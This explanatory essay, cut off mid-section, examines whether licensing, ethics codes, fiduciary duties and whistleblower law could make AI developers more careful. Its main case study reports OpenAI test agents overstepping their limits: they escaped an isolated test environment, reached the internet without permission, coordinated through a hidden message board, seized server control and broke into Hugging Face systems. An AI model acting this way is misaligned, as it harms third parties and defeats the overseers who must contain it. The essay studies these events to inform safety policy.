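# Professional Licensing, Ethics Codes and Fiduciary Duties as Safety Incentives in AI Development

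## The people and companies that decide how safely AI is built

Professional licences, codes of ethics and fiduciary duties are rules for work that can badly hurt people who cannot check it. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, pilots and many engineers work under some mix of them. Since about 2019, some lawyers, ethicists and computing bodies have proposed extending these rules to artificial intelligence. Some want AI developers to form a regulated profession. Others want AI companies to owe legal duties to their users, to a stated mission or to the public. Both groups hope this will lead to fewer AI systems that hurt people through carelessness, misuse or behaviour their makers never intended.

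The proposals matter most for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies largely decide for themselves how to test a model, how closely to monitor it and when to stop. How careful they are therefore depends a good deal on what their people gain or lose by being careful.

### What each person gains by speed

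Engineers testing a new model often have to decide what to do when it does something nobody asked it to do. They can let the test continue, or stop it and find out why the model did that.

If the test finishes on time, the engineer has a result to show and her colleagues can get on with their work. If she stops it, she loses hours or days, and if the alarm proves false, she will find it harder to stop the next test. Her manager has promised the results by a set date, and the executive above him has promised a release. Every week of delay gives competitors a chance to take customers. For the directors, delay means a missed plan and perhaps a harder time raising money. Investors gain a great deal from speed because the value of their shares depends on the company staying near the front, and they can lose no more than they invested. Employees often hold shares too, so the engineer has a little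 of the same interest in speed.

These people are unlikely to be hurt themselves if the model causes harm. If it damages someone else's property, the owner pays first and can recover the money only through a settlement or a court. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

Suppose the odd behaviour has a chance *p* of ending in an accident that does harm *H*, the decider would bear a share *s* of that harm, and stopping the test would cost the decider *D*. A purely self-interested decider stops when *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *D*. With invented figures, a 1% chance of a $100 million accident is an expected loss of $1 million, so a stop that costs $200,000 is well worth it for the world as a whole. But a company that would pay only a tenth of the damage faces an expected loss of $100,000, half the cost of stopping, so it continues the test.

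Most proposed reforms target one of these variables. The threat of losing a licence or paying damages raises *s*. Protection for staff who refuse unsafe work lowers *D*. Shared standards help people judge *p*. A fiduciary duty works differently, because it obliges the decision-maker to count someone else's harm as their own. The calculation leaves out conscience, although many people in these companies have one.

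### OpenAI and Hugging Face, summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, running programs and using tools. To measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI had left off the safeguards that its public products carry, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. An internal research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, is the fullest record of who decided what.

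Months before July, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to New York Times reporting carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces a further passage, in which the workers say that no additional security protocols followed. Staff also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Internal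 warnings about security in general date from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

The first concrete sign came in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another on an internal file server. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw an agent using the server this way and instances of forbidden internet access.

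On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI does not explain the advice in its account of that day. The on-call staff faced almost exactly the same choice as the engineer in the example above.

A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the file server. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the security holes they knew about and told the software's supplier. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to the times in the report, the agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight on 8 July.

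OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly explains why the company resumed so soon. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or grasp what the agents' communication meant, although one team had seen the board in late May and the responders of 27 June had traced an alarm to it. The leaders treated the problem as a broken server, and the repair happened to wipe the message board, the best evidence that they had a different problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concedes a similar mistake about the whole affair, which the company first understood mainly as a security issue and only later as models resorting to illegitimate means to finish hard tasks.

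Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who the intruder was. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended, and it disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July and was triggered by the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not by their attack on Hugging Face.

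The incident harmed Hugging Face first, while OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The damage was limited, though Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI also faced consequences. It shut down the prototype, and Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a general slowing of its model development in August. Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. In hindsight, stopping one test on 27 June would have set OpenAI back very little.

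People disagree about how much blame this deserves. OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the evidence strongly suggests the hack was foreseeable and avoidable. The two sides largely agree on the dates but disagree about the reasons for the decisions, where the evidence is weaker. The dates come from OpenAI's own logs, whereas the claim that release schedules took priority over safety relies on e-mails that reporters saw and on unnamed staff. The claim is plausible, but nobody has shown that commercial pressure shaped the advice of 27 June in particular. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models hacking real systems during tests.

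As part of its remedies, OpenAI plans to spell out who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. When a severe alert comes in, the teams on call must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop, who carried it in June, to those who want to continue, and so removes much of *D* for whoever is on duty. But OpenAI set this rule for itself and can change it.

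### What makes an occupation a profession

In the stricter sense of the word, a profession has four features: it controls who may enter, its members share standards, they owe a duty to the public, and a disciplinary body can punish those who fall short. Medicine has all four. A hospital doctor needs a licence, follows standards set outside the hospital, owes duties to the public that the hospital cannot waive, and can lose the right to practise anywhere.

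AI development has some elements of this. Entry is open, since a company may hire anyone it likes to train a model. Standards exist, but many of those with any force inside a company are the company's own. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which it writes and revises itself, to decide whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework had gone 17 months without an update by September 2026. Discipline consists of dismissal by an employer, who can fire an engineer for carelessness or for too much caution. No outside body can bar a reckless engineer from taking the same job at another company. Many developers clearly feel a duty to the public, and OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, but an individual engineer has no professional duty to the public that overrides her employer's instructions.

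In a speech reported by O'Sullivan (2026) in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, said professionalism involves moments "in which you're required to challenge something, even if doing so is awkward". The two OpenAI employees who wrote to their executives did so by choice, without the professional duty that would have required them to write and given them a rule to cite.

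That would have helped with a warning that executives overruled. A licence does not ensure that information is shared, so it would have done less about the message board, where the problem was that one group did not know what another had seen.

### Licences for people, companies and models

An occupational licence is legal permission that a person must hold to do a kind of work, so someone who loses it cannot do that work, at least for a time. Certification is a voluntary credential, and losing it mostly does some damage to a person's reputation. For example, BCS awards the title of Chartered IT Professional, but a programmer who loses it or never applies for it can still work as a programmer.

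In debates about AI, "licensing" can mean three different schemes, all of which aviation uses. A pilot needs permission to fly, an airline needs permission to operate, and a new aircraft design needs approval before it carries passengers. (American regulators call all three documents certificates, but they are mandatory.) The AI equivalents would be a licence for the engineer, a licence for the company and an approval for each model.

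The United States has recently moved some way towards government approval of AI models. A June 2026 executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but the order said it imposed no licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

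A check just before release would have missed the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was never going to release it. A company licence could set conditions on work inside the laboratory. A personal licence would stay with an engineer when she changed employers. It is the only one of these three schemes that would give her a licence of her own, which she could lose if she continued the test or cite as a reason to refuse when a manager wanted it to continue.

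### Fiduciary duty

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. It applies to people whom that person, or the law, has trusted with power over that person's interests. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) lists four features of such relationships, taken from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel: the fiduciary offers a useful service that usually needs expertise; the work requires someone to hand over property or power; handing it over is risky; and the person who does so lacks the means to monitor the fiduciary.

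A trustee who manages a child's inheritance fits all four. The child cannot read the accounts, so the trustee may not buy the family house cheaply for herself, and she must invest the money with reasonable prudence. A doctor holds a different sort of power: the patient cannot tell whether an operation is necessary, and the doctor must not recommend one because it pays well.

A fiduciary must serve another person, called the beneficiary. The duty of loyalty forbids fiduciaries from serving themselves, or a competing interest, at the beneficiary's expense, and the duty of care requires them to make informed and diligent decisions. Whom these duties protect depends largely on who the beneficiary is. Employees commonly owe loyalty to their employer, so whatever duty of this kind the on-call staff had on 27 June was owed to OpenAI. Hugging Face was a third party to the decision that hurt it. A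 new duty from AI companies to their users would not obviously have protected it, at least as a victim of the break-in, but a duty to the public at large might have. OpenAI's directors do have something close to a duty to the public. Under agreements with two state attorneys general, they must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and a board committee oversees the work.

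### How the idea of an AI profession developed

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine and found that it lacked common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and real accountability. Companies and governments were then publishing many sets of ethical principles, and he argued that medicine's principles work because of the institutions around them. Boine's 2023 paper applied the fiduciary duty of loyalty to AI systems and the companies that deploy them. In 2025 the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed making AI engineering a licensed profession. She was then worried about misinformation, racial bias and chatbots that talk people into harming themselves; she told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*,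 that she had not expected rogue AI so soon. After the Hugging Face break-in, the debate moved from law reviews to professional bodies. In September 2026 Logan called the independent testing and auditing of AI an "emerging profession" and reported that four in five BCS members surveyed wanted recognised ethical training or certification. Sharma said in October that she did not think a statute could create a profession overnight. In her view, engineers would first have to meet, share what they know and build common norms, and she hopes this would give them a way to dissent from an order without having to resign.

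## Why one engineer's refusal rarely stops unsafe work, and what could change that

An engineer who refuses to run an unsafe test can lose her job without stopping the test, because her manager can hand it to a colleague. If she expects that to happen, she has little reason to refuse. Sharma hopes that a profession would let engineers dissent without having to resign, but even then a colleague could still run the test.

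### Society, the company and the developer

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, call this a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals hold back because doing so would hurt them too much. In their account, society wants ethical AI, and the company wants profit and a place in the market. The developer wants ethical AI too, since she has to live with the results, but she mainly wants to keep her job.

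Strümke and her colleagues give the example of a hiring tool whose developers discover, late in the project, that it discriminates against minorities and that fixing this may make it perform worse. The developers can tell management, but management may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The example generalises from conversations with developers who approached the researchers at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs over such problems. These conversations are decent evidence that the dilemma exists, but not of how common it is.

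Some researchers have suggested placing ethicists in development teams. Strümke and colleagues reply that an ethicist employed by the company would face the same dilemma as its other employees. They want AI development to become a single profession, modelled on medicine, with one code of ethics and a mandatory licence for everyone who builds medium- or high-risk systems. National bodies would keep registers of developers and update the code, and developers who broke it could lose their licences.

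A licence gives a developer a reason to refuse unsafe work even when her employer insists, but she is protected mainly by other developers being licensed too. Her employer gains little by firing her if it knows that any replacement would follow the same code. There must therefore be only one code. If there were several, developers and the public could not tell which norms applied, and large companies could sponsor a body whose code suited them.

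Companies also face a social dilemma, because a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. Strümke and colleagues argue that solving the developers' dilemma solves this one too, because no company can gain an advantage from unethical work if none can find people willing to do it. They also support laws on companies, but expect companies to look for loopholes.

Collective refusal works only if it affects every competitor. If one rival can still hire people willing to do the work, the refusals put careful companies at a greater disadvantage. Companies can also cut back on safety to compete without assigning anyone an obviously unethical task that a code would require them to refuse. They can hire fewer testers, shorten a schedule or, as OpenAI did on 7 July, restart a test after a repair that seemed to have fixed the problem.

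### How many people have to refuse

Suppose an engineer refuses to continue a test, and her company can ask ten other people to take over. Each refuses independently with probability *q*. The test stops only if all ten refuse, which has probability *q*¹⁰. Even if each person is 90% likely to refuse, the test stops only 35% of the time. At 99%, it stops 90% of the time.

| Chance that each person refuses | Work stops with 3 possible replacements | With 10 | With 100 |
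|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Refusal is most effective where skills are scarce. A company may have hundreds of candidates for a job that needs a competent programmer, but only three for one that needs a rare specialist. Refusals that fail to stop the work can still slow it down. In a large pool where each person is 90% likely to refuse, the company has to ask ten people on average to find one who is willing.

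The same arithmetic applies to the first engineer. If she thinks her colleagues would each refuse half the time, she risks her job for a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping the test. If she thinks they would refuse 99% of the time, her chance is 90%, and the risk looks much more worthwhile. Expectations can therefore sustain themselves, because engineers have little reason to refuse unless they expect nearly all their colleagues to do the same. If codes change behaviour at all, which experimenters have tested, a binding code could help mainly by changing what engineers expect of one another.

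One of the example's generous assumptions is that nearly everyone belongs to the profession. Suppose instead that eight of the ten replacements are members who refuse 99% of the time, and the other two are outsiders who refuse half the time. The chance of stopping the test falls from 90% to 23%. A real manager would do better still by going straight to the outsiders. A mandatory licence would make that illegal, but somebody would have to decide who counts as an AI developer. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that AI teams include members of other professions and people with no accreditation, and that companies could claim their employees are not AI developers.

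Engineers also have to agree on what is unsafe. The assumption that each decides independently may be too pessimistic here. If a clear rule covered 90% of unsafe tests, and all the engineers refused those tests and none refused the rest, each engineer would still refuse 90% of the time. But the work would stop 90% of the time, instead of the 35% expected if they decided independently. In this example, a clear rule achieves as much as raising each engineer's willingness to refuse from 90% to 99%.

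Such rules are hard to write for systems that behave in new ways. Strümke and colleagues cite Gogoll and colleagues, who argue that codes of conduct give software developers barely any guidance. Protection for people who refuse would also have made no difference if OpenAI's on-call staff sincerely believed on 27 June that the test could safely continue.

A national licence does not bind engineers in another country, so a company with offices abroad may be able to move refused work there. Medicine has a milder form of this problem because most patients need a doctor nearby, whereas people can use an AI model over the internet wherever its developers live. Strümke and colleagues therefore want international institutions as well as national ones. AI agents that can do engineers' work are another substitute for those who refuse, and no professional body can discipline an AI agent.

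### The Challenger launch and Project Maven

In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, warned his managers that the rockets' rubber seals could fail and kill the crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch of *Challenger*, he and other engineers advised against flying. After NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart the next day, and all seven people on board died.

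McDonald's refusal failed as in the example, because the company needed only one signature and another person was willing to give it. Boisjoly had a different problem. He later told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove it safe. They had worrying evidence about cold seals but no proof. A right to refuse would not have given them proof, but a rule that stopped the launch until someone had shown it to be safe might have been enough. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts follows the same principle.

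Boisjoly gave the commission internal documents about the seals. Afterwards he was isolated at work and left the company. His case shows that an expert can warn the right people, in time and for the right reasons, and still be overruled. But it is a single disaster, which people remember because he was right, so we can't infer from it how often engineers object to launches that turn out well.

Google's employees had more success in 2018, although they had no licensed profession behind them. Thousands signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

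Google's staff had numbers and publicity on their side, and their skills would have been hard to replace. Withdrawing probably also cost Google little, because the contract was small compared with its other business. Mass refusal does not necessarily serve safety, since OpenAI's staff had similar leverage in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman.

The Pentagon, though, replaced Google and continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons. Its employees had solved the developers' dilemma inside one company for a while, but other companies could still find people to do the work. This is a fairly direct problem for the claim that solving the dilemma among engineers also solves it among companies, unless the ethics code covers the whole industry.

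### What California protects

Legal protection can make refusal less risky for engineers by limiting how employers may retaliate. But most whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger more than those who only refuse to contribute to it.

The main American law written for AI staff is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, which applies to companies that train the largest models. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research group LawAI, explains that the bill protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but protects only "covered employees" who report a danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Depending on how broadly that definition is read, it could include much of a company's security staff or only a few members of the safety team.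 LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

The danger must also come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the statute counts only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. LawAI points out that New York protects people who report significant harm to even one person.

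If an OpenAI engineer had wanted to report the June test as too dangerous, the statute would have covered the agents' behaviour, because it includes AI cyberattacks carried out without human oversight. But she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour could lead to a disaster of the size the statute requires, and the actual break-in at Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

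The engineer might have found it easier to argue that the company was breaking its own rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company, and to comply with it. Breaching the framework therefore breaks the law, and any employee may report it. This gives a company's promises legal force, but it also lets the company influence how much its staff can report, because a vague framework gives them far less to cite than a precise one.

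California's labour code already forbids employers in all industries from punishing employees who refuse to take part in something that would violate a statute. An engineer could probably use it to refuse a test that broke her company's published framework. It would not help her refuse a test that was dangerous but legal.

If the company punishes her anyway, she can sue for damages and seek an injunction. The law also shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. But the state can fine the company only up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These protections also exclude contractors, even though AI companies often use them to test their models. The California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the late changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion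 of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the amendments weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the person who made a report a monthly update and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A warning like the one that two OpenAI employees e-mailed to executives could reach the board this way, if it concerned a qualifying danger or violation. This would help with a problem that lasts for months, but would be little use in an emergency like the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which took only three days.

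If no law has been broken, an employee who reports a danger outside the company may keep her job but fail to stop the work. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they are doing.

### The federal bill and the European rules

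The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people, including contractors and former staff, and more kinds of warning. Workers could tell a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor about a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the conduct broke no law and threatened no catastrophe. A worker who lost her job for reporting could get it back with double back pay, interest and legal costs, and no contract could waive these rights. She would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could generally go to court if it had not decided within 180 days.

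The bill has no clause about refusing to do the work. It would protect an engineer who told her supervisor that a test was dangerous, but if she then refused to run it, the company could fire her and say that it did so for the refusal, not the warning. Truck drivers have clearer protection. Under the Surface Transportation Assistance Act, an employer may not punish a driver for refusing to operate a vehicle that she reasonably believes could seriously injure her or the public. There is no obvious obstacle to a similar clause for AI engineers, although the danger from a model is usually harder to judge than the danger from bad brakes.

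Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, support the bill but identify three other gaps. The bill makes a secrecy agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but does not punish a company for imposing one, so staff who do not know the agreement is void may still obey it. American securities regulators treat imposing such an agreement as an offence in itself, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. The bill also leaves out unpaid outside researchers, whose access to a model the company can cut off. And it does not say whether taking away an employee's shares counts as retaliation.

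For an engineer deciding whether to refuse, shares may matter more than salary. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. According to LawAI, the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that new legislation was needed.

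By June 2026 the bill had been in committee for more than a year without action, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described all of these as proposals.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive already protects a wider group of people, including employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect family members, which may discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to cover reports of breaches of the act, from 2 August 2026 according to the act's timetable.

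The European directive generally protects staff only if they report an actual or likely breach of the law, so danger alone is not enough. But the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. Like the American bill, it mainly covers reporting and gives engineers no general right to refuse dangerous work.

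### When staff do speak up

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

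In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) side with the researchers and add details from their accounts. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's e-mail and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. The three writers help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they are not neutral, but OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

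Even if the researchers are right, they might struggle to use the laws described above. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. As AI companies rely more on outside evaluators, the conversations that matter most for safety may go unprotected. The researchers might have other claims, such as over their internal warnings, but they would have to show that those warnings contributed to the dismissals. That is hard to show because employers rarely admit to retaliation and can easily cite a breach of confidentiality, whether or not it was the real reason.

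Going public can have a much faster effect. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher spoke openly in September 2026 about AI escaping human control. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to the press. Caution is reasonable because a document about a model's weaknesses could also help an attacker, but the European rule shows that a law can allow public disclosure as a last resort.

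Better evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. Many of the employees who came forward lost their jobs or their standing at work as a result. Employees were much more likely to expose fraud in healthcare, because whistleblowers there can often claim a share of what the government recovers.

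This suggests that AI companies' staff are worth protecting, and that protection alone may be too little. The federal bill would restore what a whistleblower had lost but would not pay a reward, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The comparison with fraud has limits, though. Fraud leaves false accounts and missing money, and a court can usually establish afterwards whether it happened. An engineer who warns about a model is often predicting an accident, and if the company listens to her, nobody may ever know whether she was right, which would make it hard to decide how large her reward should be.

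Another approach is to require people to report violations. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led the Securities and Exchange Commission to adopt such a rule for lawyers who practise before it. A lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation must tell the company's chief lawyer, or both the chief lawyer and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, she must normally go to a committee of independent directors or the full board. In certain cases she may then tell the Commission, but she does not have to. The Commission can discipline a lawyer who fails to report within the company as required, including by barring her from practising before it.

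A duty like this helps the person who has to deliver bad news, because she can say she had no choice. If the two OpenAI employees had been under one, they would have had to take their warning to the board even after the executives replied about release dates. The directors would then have known about the weak monitoring months before July, though they could still have decided to carry on.

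## Whether codes of ethics and oaths change behaviour

American lawyers have a strong reason to follow the reporting rule, because the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar them from practising before it if they don't. Software developers' professional associations also expect members to report danger, but a developer who doesn't report it can keep working.

A code of ethics might change behaviour in three ways, even if the penalty for breaking it is small. It could inform people of duties they did not know they had. It could remind them of their principles when they are tempted to ignore them. And it could give them grounds to object, since it is easier to tell a manager that something breaks the profession's code than that it feels wrong. This third effect matters most for the social dilemma, because an engineer has more reason to refuse if she expects her colleagues to cite the same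 rule.

### What the ACM and IEEE expect of members

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the engineering body IEEE, two of the largest associations in computing, both have codes of ethics. The ACM adopted its first code in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. Under the current version, members should avoid harm, report signs of risk and consider blowing the whistle if their leaders do nothing. They should also take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. IEEE members commit to putting the public's safety, health and welfare first, and to promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public.

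The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint code of ACM and IEEE-CS, goes into more detail. For example, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. According to the code's preamble, aspirations without such details "can become high sounding but empty".

These codes would have backed the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. They would have helped the on-call staff of 27 June much less, who first had to work out whether an alarm meant danger.

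The associations can expel a member who breaks their codes, but Mittelstadt points out that an expelled developer can keep practising where no licence is required. The threat of expulsion also has no effect on developers who never joined.

### Testing the ACM code on developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and chose what to do in 11 dilemmas on topics such as users' data, code quality and honesty to customers. About half of them saw a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards.

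The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cut their emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

This is decent evidence against a very large effect, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a single dilemma. The comparison group had also read a vague reminder about ethics. Everyone answered alone, with no manager to resist or colleagues to persuade, so the experiment could not show whether a code helps people object.

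Most of the professionals in the study did not know beforehand that the ACM had a code of ethics. Of the 105, only 51 had heard of the ACM, and 39 of those knew it had a code.

People may learn more from news stories than from principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal chose to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may be more careful anyway, so the story may not have caused the difference. An AI company could test the idea cheaply by teaching some of its new engineers about the Hugging Face break-in and comparing their later decisions with those of the other new engineers.

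Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several experiments in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Such organisations probably differ in other ways too, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

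### Promises to be honest

An oath adds a personal promise, often made just before the person has a chance to break it. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in an online sorting task and then reported their earnings. The researchers took 35% of the reported amount as a "tax" for the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by underreporting.

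Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised the share of tax that people paid, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The table gives the raw averages for some of them.

| Oath | Average share of tax paid | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to report income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
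| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Plain promise, sworn on one's honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Plain promise, made to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Oaths that named the act or the rule worked best, while those that appealed to character, honour or trust had little effect. This ranking is only suggestive, because no oath did significantly better than the plain promise once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. People paid slightly more on average if they took the oath just before reporting (87.4%) than if they took it before the task (85.0%). The most successful oath also worked better when people retyped it than when they ticked a box.

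Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best, according to the preprint of the same study, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024). Anyone drafting an oath for AI engineers should therefore test several versions.

Smaller experiments give similar but less certain results. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% with a truth-telling oath, but the difference could be due to chance. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average benefit, but in one of its studies the oath increased dishonesty. The paper also notes that earlier research had found little evidence that oaths work outside the laboratory.

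### Bankers and their professional identity

Supporters of an AI profession hope that engineers who see themselves as professionals will be more careful. An experiment on bankers suggests that the effect of seeing oneself as a professional depends on what people associate with their job.

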